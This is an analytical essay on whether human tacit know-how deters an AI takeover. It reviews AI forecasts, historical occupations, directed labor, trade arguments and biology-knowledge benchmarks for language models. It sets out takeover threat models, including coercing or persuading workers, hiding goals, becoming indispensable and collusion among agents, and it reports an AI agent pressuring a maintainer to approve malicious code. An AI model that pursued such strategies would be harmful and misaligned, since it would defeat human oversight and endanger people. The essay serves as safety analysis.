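The scenario weakens the deterrent because an AI system with decades' worth of chips to scavenge could survive while it relearned the lost know-how needed for production. But the deterrent also depends on what the system would gain by cooperating with people. A system that started again with two robots would give up a working industrial economy and probably many years of growth, so it would need a strong reason to prefer this to cooperation.

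### What recent forecasts add

Two publications from autumn 2026 make Cotra's dates look more plausible. Both are mostly about cognitive progress, so they support only half of her case.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *Q3.5 Timelines Update* for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They now think an AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Three months earlier, even the one who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

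Their main evidence is METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because AI is helping with the research. They calculate that AI alone accounts for a 1.7-fold speed-up. In their most aggressive earlier model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

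An AI that can replace the best researchers is close to what Cotra calls parity in AI research. If such an AI arrives in 2027, it will come about three years earlier than her April estimates implied. That would leave perhaps eight years for the physical work before 2036, instead of five.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts that the evidence extends even to white-collar work. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and that a lack of data may hold back other fields. Chipmaking, with its trade secrets and unwritten know-how, could easily be one of them.

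According to Rodriguez's summary, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, thinks superintelligent AI would convert car factories to make robots, much as governments redirected factories in wartime, and would create a robot economy within months. The speed-up at Anthropic is not evidence for this physical step.

The other publication, Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), reviews 18 months of predictions. It finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. In August 2025, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level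 of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026.

Cotra made the same kind of mistake in January 2026. The best AI model could then complete software tasks of about five hours with 50% reliability, and she guessed that this length would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative.

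Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate, and others have been too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which the median prediction for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual score was 40.7%. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) of the AI Futures Project found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75%.

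Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. GDP and employment are only rough measures of physical automation, but they are closer than a mathematics test to what Cotra needs to predict. People have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI learns to reason and write code, but there is no comparable record of them underestimating how fast it automates mines, power stations and repair work.

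## The case that AI could take control while still needing people

Lee and Cotra disagree about when AI systems could survive without people. An AI system that wanted to rule people rather than kill them might not have to wait until it could. If it needs workers to make chips and repair power lines, it has a reason to keep them alive, but not necessarily to leave them in charge. Slave owners, for example, had a reason to feed the people they enslaved because they depended on their labor, but this dependence gave them no reason to end slavery.

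Writers who take this view reject premise 4 of the deterrent argument because they think an AI system that seized control could force or persuade the specialists to keep working.

### Why control takes less independence than extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. The research group AI Impacts replied that killing everyone would be suicide for the AI too. It estimates that a graphics chip lasts about five to seven years, far less than the decades that the two-robot scenario assumed. An AI system might hope to work everything out alone, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would probably notice, because an AI making its own chips is much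 easier to detect than one hiding its goals.

This last point holds only while people can still stop the AI. An AI that had already secured power could practise chipmaking openly, while the existing human workforce kept the fabs running in case it failed. Becoming self-sufficient this way would be much less risky than doing so in secret before taking control.

A 2025 study at RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, illustrates how much harder extinction is than control. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change, leaving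 aside whether it would try. They concluded that extinction would be immensely hard for an AI to cause, though not impossible.

According to Vermeer, an AI could cause human extinction only if it met all four of these conditions. First, it would need to have extinction as an objective. Second, it would need to control the physical systems that create the threat. Third, it would need both to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough. Fourth, it would need to keep operating without people, because some would survive the collapse of society and the AI would have to complete the extinction without human support.

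An AI system that wanted only control would still have to win people's help, but it could skip the last requirement, since it would never have to manage without that help. The team deliberately set aside every outcome short of extinction, including the collapse of society, so we can't infer from its conclusion how hard a takeover would be.

Cotra thinks AI could hold firm control while people still did key physical tasks, and she warns developers not to wait for obviously self-sufficient AI before putting safeguards in place. She also suggests watching for AI systems that try to make themselves more self-sufficient, since a system attempting a takeover in the near future would do this.

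### How an AI system might get human help

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, make their version of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they expect an early superintelligence to begin by getting individual people to act for it in the physical world, perhaps by paying, persuading or blackmailing them. Control over infrastructure would give it more leverage, and robots would eventually let it act for itself. In the book's fictional scenario, which SuperSummary's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* recounts, the AI tries to preserve the people who run the infrastructure it depends on until robots can replace them. The AI's dependence on people affects the order of events in the story but doesn't prevent the takeover or save anyone.

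Their real-world example is Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X. It asked for money to hire a server, its audience sent donations, and it eventually held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency. This is good evidence that people will give money to an AI that openly asks for it, but much weaker evidence that an AI could get a fab's staff to work against their own interests, since the donors presumably risked only money they could spare.

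There is at least one recent example of AI deception. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in 2026 that an AI agent had tried to pressure a software maintainer into approving malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

An AI system could also gain power over people by being useful to them. MIRI's *The Problem* predicts that a superintelligent adversary would "make itself indispensable or undetectable" until it could win, and that AI will become so entangled with the world economy that shutting it down gets steadily more disruptive. People's dependence on AI would weaken the deterrent, because engineers can use their know-how as leverage only if they can bear the consequences of withholding it. If hospitals, banks and food deliveries all ran on the same AI systems, a strike that shut those systems down would hurt the strikers and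 their families too.

Such a takeover doesn't require a single AI far smarter than any human. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities in research and planning could defeat humanity if they coordinated with each other to overthrow it.

Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and objects that intelligence is not the same as power. The AI in the story gets past a series of obstacles, many of which people could make harder. For example, AI companies could tighten their security and have cheap language models check a more capable system's messages for signs of malice. Billions of other AI agents might also exist by then, and some might resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nobody would know how to steer those agents well enough to keep them on humanity's side, so the agents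 might collude with each other. Kraus thinks that steering them may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, and that it needn't be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

These seem to be reasonable grounds for doubting that a takeover would succeed. But they would apply equally if every skill were already written down, so they don't support the claim that tacit knowledge deters takeover. Someone defending that claim would have to argue that AI couldn't rule skilled people profitably even after defeating them.

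### What conquerors got from industrial workers

Political scientists have argued about almost exactly this. The conventional view was that a modern population would bog its conqueror down with strikes, sabotage and deliberately slow work. Peter Liberman tested it in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which Stephen Brooks reviews at length. Liberman studied five occupations of industrial societies in the twentieth century:

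- Belgium and Luxembourg, 1914–1918
- the Ruhr and Rhineland in Germany, 1923–1924
- the Japanese empire, 1910–1945
- Nazi-occupied Western Europe, 1940–1944
- the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, 1945–1989

Liberman found that resistance fell as the conqueror became more ruthless. The Nazis suppressed resistance effectively and took a great deal from Western Europe. Occupiers gained little from Belgium during the First World War or from the Ruhr in the first phase of its occupation, which Liberman attributes to a lack of ruthlessness.

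Liberman also thinks that modern economies have become easier for a conqueror to exploit. Stephen Van Evera had argued that an advanced economy needs computers, photocopiers and foreign travel, and that a conqueror would have to ban these because they also spread subversive ideas. Liberman replied that cameras, miniature microphones and computerised records help the police more than they help rebels. Most people in a modern economy don't grow their own food, so a conqueror can tell them to work or starve.

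Brooks accepts that Liberman refuted the assumption that modern populations always resist, but doubts that the five cases prove as much as Liberman thinks. All five are places that a conqueror managed to defeat and hold, so the sample excludes any population that fought hard enough to prevent this. The qualities that made France easy to defeat in 1940 probably also made it easy to occupy, and Britain might have been very different.

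The Soviet empire, the only case after 1945, fits Liberman's thesis worst. The Soviet Union took substantial resources out of East Germany just after the war, but hardly anything from the rest of the empire. By one estimate, the whole empire cost up to 3% of Soviet gross national product in 1980, and nearly two-thirds of that went to Eastern Europe. As late as 1988, a report that put the annual subsidy to the Eastern European allies at $17 billion shocked the Soviet premier.

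Both scholars ask whether conquest is profitable, whereas an AI ruler might care mainly about staying in power and getting enough chips. The Soviet Union held Eastern Europe for more than four decades, apparently at a loss for much of that period, which suggests that unprofitable rule can last a long time. However, the expense was a main reason the Soviets finally gave up the empire, and until then they had an economy at home to pay for it. An AI system that depended on a captured workforce would have no other economy to cover its losses.

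### Would an AI ruler do better than an occupier?

Brooks's other objections to Liberman concern skilled work, and they apply even where nobody resists. Some of them would not apply at all to an AI system that controlled the whole world. Skilled people would have nowhere to flee, though Brooks gives little weight to their flight anyway. The spread of production across countries is a problem only for a conqueror who holds some but not all of those countries. An AI system that had seized just one region would face this problem in full, because foreign firms would gradually switch to other suppliers and stop investing in the factories it held.

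An occupier's human overseers get tired and may sympathise with the people they watch, whereas an AI system could monitor every worker at once, all day. This strongly favours Liberman's side. But Brooks points out that a supervisor can't see what an engineer is thinking. To tell whether an engineer is stalling or really stuck, a supervisor has to know roughly how hard the problem is and what a good engineer would have tried by now. An AI system that knew all that would already have a good part of the engineer's know-how. Close monitoring would therefore work worst in the early years, when the AI needed the engineers most.

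The system could get around some of this by rewarding fabs with high yields and punishing those with low ones, which wouldn't require understanding what an engineer was thinking. But yield depends on hundreds of people and machines, so a few engineers who quietly let a problem persist might be hard to catch.

Brooks also expects conquest to discourage innovation. He cites the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that foreign invaders can't credibly promise to leave wealth alone, since they usually plan for the short term and face no elections or courts to hold them to it. Losing human innovation would matter less to an AI system that did its own research. It might need people only to keep existing factories running until it could replace the workers.

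But the workers might well realise that everything they taught the system would bring their replacement closer, and that it could not credibly promise them a good life afterwards. They would then have a collective reason to teach it slowly or badly. Individual engineers might still teach it well, because each would be weighing a tiny effect on humanity's future against immediate pay or threats.

An AI ruler could probably keep captured fabs running, though with lower yields and slower improvement than willing engineers would achieve. If so, premise 4 would fail, because it requires the know-how to vanish. The deterrent would shrink to the value of the lost production, and an AI system that badly wanted control, or feared that people were about to shut it down, might accept that loss.

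### Directed labor

Even this weaker deterrent depends on workers having expertise that the AI lacks. Directed labor would remove much of the deterrent, because the AI would supply the expertise to workers without specialist training. A worker would wear an earpiece and a camera that showed the AI what the worker saw. The AI would identify the fault, choose the next step, describe it through the earpiece and check the result.

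Lee accepts that this could be possible a decade or more before robots are ready, but doubts that people would put up with it.

Lee's estimate that AI would need tens of millions of workers matters less than who could fill the jobs. AI Impacts considers the possibility that an AI system would enslave or persuade the people whose skills it needed, and argues that winning over all of them would be significantly harder than persuading a small, hand-picked group. This is a good argument while specialists are irreplaceable. Once the AI has their expertise, it can replace anyone who refuses with almost anyone who is willing. If 99% of the world's roughly 8.3 billion people refused, 83 million would be left, which might be enough to meet Lee's estimate. This calculation favors the AI, because it counts children and assumes that willing people could move to the mines and power lines that needed them.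 Even so, a boycott would have to be almost universal to succeed.

Liberman's evidence also seems to weaken Lee's doubt that people would put up with such a life. Many people in occupied countries presumably hated their rulers and worked for them anyway. An AI system could also pay well, and the work might not look like servitude at first.

Directed labor would weaken Brooks's side of the argument too. Codification would turn much of an engineer's job back into simple physical work that an overseer can easily check. The AI would specify which screw to turn and could see whether the worker had turned it.

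So codification could undermine the tacit-knowledge deterrent well before robots were ready, and slow progress in robotics wouldn't prevent that. If AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years but took 50 years to become self-sufficient, as Lee thinks possible, it might need people's physical labor but very little of their expertise for about 40 years. That period would be much shorter on Cotra's faster timetable for robots.

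However, an AI system could copy a skill stored in a network's weights into another machine, but not into a person. It would have to put the skill into words, and the worker would have to learn whatever the words left out, which is the gap Polanyi described. Directed labor would therefore probably work best when the hard part is knowing what to do, such as which setting to change on a machine that runs hot. It would probably work worst when the task requires manual skill, which trials of AI-guided novices have begun to test. Workers who did the same delicate job every day would also develop tacit skills, which would give them some of the leverage that the specialists had lost.

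## The case that trade with people outlasts their know-how advantage

Directed labor would leave people with physical work to sell but little expertise. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein (2026) argue that even then an AI system might do better to pay people than to fight them. They want the law to let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that an AI could trade for what it wanted and would have something to lose by attacking. Their model, a repeated game between humans and AI, works only while people have something to sell.

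In the long run, Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human labor. People could also trade resources, such as computing power for vaccines, but Salib and Goldstein concede that this trade would end once each resource had gone to whoever valued it most.

### Absolute and comparative advantage

A party has an absolute advantage at a task if it can do the task at lower cost than others. Fab engineers' know-how gives them such an advantage. Salib and Goldstein think people may keep some absolute advantages for longer than expected, for example in delicate manual work, but expect them to run out eventually. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives a reason: human judgement stays valuable where nobody can yet measure what it does, but this advantage is "strictly provisional", because better measurement lets machines take over work that used to require intuition.

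Comparative advantage depends on what each party gives up by doing a task. In Salib and Goldstein's example, Alice is a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. Betty, an accountant, can prepare Alice's tax return in an hour for $300. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would lose $500 in fees, so she hires Betty and comes out $200 ahead. Alice would do her own taxes only if she billed less than $600 an hour.

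Codifying Betty's expertise wouldn't change this, because Alice is already better at Betty's job than Betty is. Alice becoming a more valuable lawyer wouldn't hurt Betty either. If Alice billed $2,000 an hour, the half hour would cost her $1,000 and hiring Betty would save her $700. So the argument might hold even if premise 3, the claim that people have know-how that AI lacks, is false.

Salib and Goldstein build on the economist Noah Smith, who applies the same reasoning to AI in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. Suppose a given amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor can provide an appointment worth $200. Even though the AI is five times better at medicine, it is better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient, because together they produce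 $2,200.

### The AI that looks for prime numbers

Salib and Goldstein then imagine an AI whose goal is to discover as many prime numbers as possible. It does everything better than people, including looking after its own hardware. Unlike Alice, it isn't short of time, because it can copy itself and work in parallel. But each copy needs chips and electricity. If chips are scarce, using some to steer a maintenance robot leaves fewer for finding primes. The AI may prefer to hire people to look after the server racks and give them in return something that takes little computation to produce, such as a vaccine formula.

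This works under two conditions:

1. A scarce resource limits what the AI can do at the margin, and human labor uses relatively little of that resource.
2. The AI gives up a lot whenever it diverts a unit of that resource from its best use.

Neither condition limits how intelligent the AI can be. Salib and Goldstein think an AI without opportunity costs would have to be almost omnipotent, able to do as many things as it wanted. But a much weaker AI with modest goals might also have no opportunity costs, and so fail the second condition. An AI that wanted to find primes could always use more chips, because there are infinitely many primes, but one that wanted only to keep itself running might have chips to spare for steering robots.

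### Why it matters whether chips or energy run short

Suppose a robot needs one unit of energy and an hour of chip time to do an hour of rack maintenance, while a person needs three units of energy, counting food and heating, but no chips. An AI with plenty of energy but too few chips should hire the person, because that frees an hour of chip time for finding primes. If it has plenty of chips but too little energy, it should use the robot and save two units of energy.

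Salib and Goldstein concede that the energy-limited AI would also have a strong incentive to seize the world's power production and "let humans starve in the dark".

They reply that a powerful AI might help build fusion reactors, after which chips would be the limit again. That could happen, but the same AI might also get much better at making chips, and then energy would again be the limit.

Smith has a better reason to expect chips to stay scarce. By a rule of thumb called Rock's Law, the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices haven't changed much over time. Smith infers that chip production is limited mainly by things people don't need for their own consumption, rather than by energy.

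The unwritten know-how of fab engineers is probably one of those obstacles. If AI learned it, chips would be easier to make, and energy would be more likely to become the limit. So trade may depend on people's know-how more than the story of Alice and Betty suggests. Codifying that know-how wouldn't remove anyone's comparative advantage, but it could help undermine the first condition that makes the advantage worth something.

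Horses show what can happen when two kinds of worker compete for the same resources. They were good at pulling things, and their feed was getting cheaper when motor vehicles arrived. But they needed urban land for stables and people's time for their care, and owners could use both more profitably elsewhere. Noah Smith writes in Noahpinion that people sent their horses to the glue factory. He therefore favors laws to stop data centers from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. Such laws would protect people only while a human government could enforce them, and Smith's essay assumes that people own the AI.

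### Cheap robots and copies

Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the cheapest available worker will be human. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AGI will not make labor worthless* objected that AI could create its own low-skilled workers that cost less than people. For example, Alice would stop hiring Betty if she could buy a machine that did her taxes for $100. Another commenter replied that robots are physical objects and can't multiply as fast as software. That is a good reason to expect a delay in replacing human workers, but not to expect people to have a permanent role.

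A related objection is that computing power will become so cheap that AI can do everything. Noahpinion answers that a richer society finds ever more valuable uses for AI, so using it for minor jobs always means giving something up. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, partly supports this with a formal model of an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. If AI shares a worker's main task, the wage settles at

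wage = p × α

where p is the output that one more unit of computing power would produce, and α is the number of units needed to replicate the worker. In the basic model p approaches a fixed positive number, and it can keep rising if AI also does scientific research. Either way, human work keeps some value because it saves computing power.

But Restrepo's model also suggests that AI would lose little by doing without people. Total computing power keeps growing, while the amount of computing power that human work saves is capped. Suppose AI systems had 99 times as much computing power as they would need to replicate all human work. Losing every human worker would then reduce output by at most about 1%.

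AI would also do at least some of every essential job itself, because an economy that relied on a fixed number of people for an essential input couldn't keep growing. So, contrary to a common reading of comparative advantage, the two sides wouldn't specialize completely when one of them is enormous. The prime-seeking AI might employ human technicians alongside its own maintenance robots, and it could survive without the humans.

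Physical work might take longer to automate than cognitive work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that machines need far more computing power for physical work than for thinking. In a numerical example where computing power grows by about 22% a year, machines can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after 92.

The 92-year figure shouldn't carry much weight. Bara seems to have used an estimate of the world's AI computing power per second, 10²² operations, as the total for a year. A year has about 32 million seconds, and correcting for this puts the date for physical work only about six years away. However, the example includes only about 500,000 full-time workers. With a billion workers, the corrected date would be about 44 years away.

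*Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), cites an analysis of tasks that computer vision could already take over. The analysis estimated that employing people for some of these tasks would remain cost-effective for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

### Wages too low to live on

Even if AI systems would rather hire people than do everything themselves, the wages might be too low to live on. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, points out that comparative advantage is compatible with arbitrarily low wages. In a standard economic model, the wage is proportional to L^(a−1), where L is the total supply of labor and a is a number between 0 and 1. AI that can do any job adds to L. If a were 0.6 and the supply of labor grew a hundredfold while machinery and technology stayed the same, wages would fall by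 about 84%.

Technology wouldn't stay the same, and Barnett thinks AI-driven innovation could raise wages for many years. In the long run, though, he expects innovation to slow and resources such as land and energy to become the limit. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence because workers would starve and the resulting labor shortage would push wages back up. An AI worker needs to earn only its running costs, which could be lower than a human's cost of living. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance of wages falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years.

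He adds that people could still live well on dividends, government welfare or charity. But they would have to keep their property or their governments, or rely on the goodwill of whoever takes over.

Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful, arguing that if working chips are immensely valuable to AI, it will pay people well to maintain them. This doesn't follow, as the example of Alice and Betty shows. Alice would pay up to $500, but if thousands of accountants wanted the job, competition could push the price far below $300.

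In the 2025 podcast interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, the AI researcher Daniel Filan put this objection to Salib and added another, that explaining a job to people might take more effort than their labor was worth. They might need to be told, for example, which parts of a highly optimized server rack nobody may touch and which need a particular kind of broom. Salib agreed that either problem could prevent worthwhile trade, and that a large oversupply of labor could push wages almost to zero.

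### When people's property is worth more than their work

Suppose a person's work is worth $20,000 a year to an AI, while the land and energy the person uses are worth $50,000. If the AI could seize the land and energy with little effort or risk, it would gain by doing so even if it lost the worker. It would gain more if it could also force the person to work.

That second possibility is a serious problem for the argument. Salib and Goldstein say that conflict destroys the gains from trade by killing the laborers, but an AI ruler could keep them alive. Comparative advantage would then determine who did which job, but the AI could still keep the proceeds. Sweeping around server racks is also easy to supervise, so coercion would probably work better on sweepers than on engineers.

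Salib replies to Filan that strong parties often trade with weak ones anyway. The United States faces no serious military barrier to seizing Guatemala's natural resources, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead because conquest would still be costly. The example shows that greater strength doesn't always make conquest worthwhile, but it is less reassuring about an AI that could take over at little expense and had a much better use for the land.

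Salib and Goldstein suggest several ways to keep cooperation attractive. People could learn new skills that complement AI, and AI systems would have a reason to help them. The law could forbid AI systems from getting better at certain tasks where people still have an absolute advantage, which would mean leaving some know-how uncodified. People could also build a "dead hand", a system that would cripple advanced chip production if AI took over. Losing that production would hurt AI badly and people much less, but the threat would deter an AI only while it still needed new chips from the affected factories.

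In the interview with Filan, Salib also says that trade doesn't have to last forever, as long as its end isn't obvious in advance, so that both sides can expect to go on gaining from it. He thinks knowing more about how long trade will last would probably help, because people could use the early years of trade to shape the later ones. For example, the law could grant an AI the right to make contracts and own property only if it accepted rules that slowed further AI progress. An AI might agree if it preferred a fairly safe income to the risk of losing a fight. People would have to strike that bargain early, while an AI still had a lot to lose by refusing.

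## How much practical know-how language models learn from text

An AI would lose less by refusing such a bargain if it already had much of people's know-how. Language models have picked up some of it from text, and they now answer many practical questions about laboratory work better than most specialists do. But in a real laboratory, novices given AI models were no more likely to finish the main tasks than people who had only the internet.

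### How text can teach what no manual states

During training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5.6 partly on publicly available information from the internet. Such information includes not only manuals that explain how a pump should work, but also forum threads where someone complains that the pump rattles on cold mornings and a stranger replies that a seal has probably shrunk. A model can't reliably predict that reply unless it has learned to connect the rattle with the seal. Students also describe failed attempts in thesis appendices, and technicians post error logs that show which faults tend to occur together.

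Each of these writers describes one fault and doesn't have to know a general rule. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit all the descriptions. The model may then judge what is probably wrong much as an experienced mechanic does, even if no mechanic ever wrote down how to do it. People can learn this way too, as the subjects did in the syllable experiments Polanyi cited.

Expert feedback can add to what a model learns from text. A company might show a chemist two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train the model to give more answers like the one she chose. She doesn't have to explain her choice, so the model can learn from a judgement she couldn't put into words. But she can judge only what appears on the screen, which won't include how firmly to tighten a valve.

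Text also has gaps and errors. People rarely write down what everyone in their workshop already knows, companies keep their best methods secret, and plenty of the advice on forums is wrong. Developers also publish little about their training data, so outsiders usually can't tell where a model got a particular answer, though they can test whether it has the know-how.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

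Most tests of this kind are about biology, because companies and governments worry that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, suggests that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting.

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, has 322 questions on fundamental, tacit and visual knowledge. Virologists with doctorates or working towards them wrote the questions and reviewed each other's work. Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with a picture, and lists four to ten statements. To get credit, a person or model must pick every true statement and no false ones. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about once in 16 tries, and a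 ten-statement question about once in 1,000.

This strict scoring helps to explain why 36 expert virologists averaged only 22.1%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. The ban on consulting colleagues probably lowered their scores. In a real laboratory, a puzzled virologist would ask a colleague, so the average understates what a working group of experts knows.

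Models overtook the experts early. TakeOverBench's web page *Biological weapons development* lists scores of 35% for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and 44% for o3, released in April 2025. According to METR (2026), o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 48% in November 2025, and GPT-6 Astra has now scored 55.8%.

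Astra's score may underestimate its knowledge, because OpenAI trains its models to refuse some questions whose answers could help a weapon maker, and a refusal earns no credit. Counting every refusal as a correct answer gives an upper limit of 63.1%, but Astra would probably have got some of those questions wrong.

Some of this knowledge is probably also in models that anyone can download. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company trained Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), including selected scientific and mathematical text and computer code. Beam's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power can copy the model, run it, and use whatever practical knowledge it contains. A high score on the virology test would show that a model had such knowledge, but not that it could carry out a project from start to finish.

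### Questions about unpublished work

A question in the virology test might still closely match something online. OpenAI built a test called TroubleshootingBench to reduce this problem. Scientists with doctorates wrote out procedures they had personally used in the laboratory. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change several of its steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each procedure, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. The model has to work out what went wrong and give a short written answer, with no list of options.

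The finished test has 52 procedures and 156 questions. OpenAI gave it to 12 other experts with doctorates and took the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its baseline. Astra scored 48.4%, or 63.5% if refusals count as correct.

OpenAI and the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific also wrote an unpublished quiz of 60 multiple-choice questions. Answering some of them would require tracking down a paper's authors or knowing people in the field. Only people who have tried the procedure themselves know the answers to others. When OpenAI released o1, every model it tested scored above the median expert's 57% on a quiz of this kind, but below the 80% that results from taking the experts' most common answer to each question.

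Astra scored 63.3% on the quiz, or 90% if refusals count as correct, so it refused or sidestepped 16 of the 60 questions and got 38 of the other 44 right, or about 86%. It seems to match the experts' combined judgement on the questions it answered, though the ones it refused may have been harder.

The table compares Astra's results on these tests and on ProtocolQA, in which experts and models diagnose errors that the test's makers added to commonly published procedures.

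| Test | Questions | Expert baseline | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 31% (about the 80th percentile) | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 36.4% (80th percentile) | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| Tacit-knowledge quiz | 60 | 80% (most common expert answers) | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 108 | 54% (80th percentile) | 41.4% | 45.4% |

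Astra's test results suggest that it can apply what it has learned to procedures it has never seen. ProtocolQA is the only test on which it falls short of the expert baseline even with refusals counted as correct. A model that simply repeated what it had read should do best on that test, because its procedures are the easiest to find online. The comparison is rough, since different experts took each test and a baseline from 12 people depends heavily on the best two or three.

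The results don't show that the necessary know-how was missing from Astra's training text. Someone may have described the same mistake for a different procedure, or Astra may have worked out the answer from general chemistry and biology. The difference hardly matters for AI's dependence on people, because a model that can supply what an expert learned from experience depends less on that expert either way.

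Astra was less successful when OpenAI asked it to predict unpublished measurements. In one test, it received laboratory results for about half of a set of altered versions of a human protein and had to predict the rest. Its best average R², a measure of how much of the variation a prediction accounts for, was 0.40, below the provisional threshold of 0.60 that OpenAI had set after consulting outside experts. A model that has absorbed much existing know-how may therefore still need experiments to learn something new.

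### Giving the same models to novices

An AI without a body can use an answer only if it can get someone or something to act on it, and directed labor would depend on this. Two studies from 2026 tested how well novices could use AI models, one with tasks done on a computer and the other with tasks done in a laboratory.

In Zhang and colleagues' computer study, novices with access to AI models scored 27.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 5.1% for novices who had only the internet and 22.2% for experts. Only ten people, from fields such as English and philosophy, took this part of the study, but the difference between novices with and without AI was very large.

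On most of the tests, the best models scored higher on their own than novices did with the models' help, so the novices had the right answer available more often than they used it. On one long design problem, novices with and without AI all got the key scientific paper at the start. The advantage of having AI disappeared, with AI users scoring 53.4% and the others 58.2%. Much of AI's benefit on the other tests may therefore have come from helping novices find the right information. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for the human participants.

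In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Zhang and colleagues used several of the same models.

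Hong and colleagues told participants what to achieve but not how, and gave them no training on the equipment beyond safety. Participants also had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a sample of RNA. The main outcome was success in all of the middle three.

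Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) achieved this, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the table below, a ratio above 1 means the group with AI did better, and the 95% confidence interval is the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
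| Measuring liquids | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide, and most are compatible with either a substantial benefit or some harm. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is good evidence against an enormous benefit from mid-2025 models, but not against a moderate one.

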